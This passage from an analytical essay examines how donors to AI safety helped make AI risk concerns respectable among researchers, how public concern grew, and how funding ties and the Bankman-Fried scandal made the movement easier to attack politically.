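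The funders can also claim some credit for making the argument respectable among experts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that by 2023, 38 per cent of surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Ten years of workshops, grants and conferences had made it easier for such researchers to express this view in public. It is unknown how many of them would have held it anyway, since nobody asked them before the grants began.

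There is little sign that donors caused the general rise in public concern. The rise came mostly after ChatGPT's release, the concern was mainly about jobs and everyday life, and opposition to data centres added to it. The five headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments moved opinion by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and few Americans have read an essay by Karnofsky. Donors probably did influence the public, but indirectly, through the scientists, reporters and employees who already knew the argument when events made it newsworthy.

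They also did not completely separate the subject from science fiction. When the Associated Press asked Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver and voter, about AI in October 2026, he used *Terminator* to explain his worries because "people relate to that". Journalists had used the same film to make fun of Price and Tallinn in 2012.

### The price of the association

The donors who helped make the subject respectable have also made it easier to attack. An opponent who would struggle to answer Hinton's arguments can talk about Moskovitz instead. David Sacks could call AI safety an industrial complex because a few fortunes pay for much of it, and the White House memo on effective altruism could go on from AI to shrimp projects because the same people fund both.

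Bankman-Fried did the most obvious damage. AFP reports that the movement grew steadily until 2022 and then had several difficult years. Anyone who learned about AI risk from the book tour in August had good reason to distrust what they had heard by December, although fraud at a cryptocurrency exchange has no bearing on whether AI systems can be controlled.

The attacks of 2026 may have begun to divide the public by party. At the start of June, YouGov found that 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the Associated Press and NORC poll published in October, about three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought so. The gap had grown from 5 points to roughly 25, though the polls' different wording may explain part of the increase. Trump had also spent September arguing that a slowdown would let China win, and many Republicans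 would have followed him regardless of who paid for AI safety research.

Still, donors can partly control how easy they are to attack. The 2025 statement on superintelligence is difficult to dismiss as the work of one movement, because Bannon and Prince Harry both signed it. Humans First became easier to dismiss that way once its founders' ties came out. If funders want conservatives to judge the argument on its merits, they would do better to support people conservatives already trust, and to publish the grants the day they make them.
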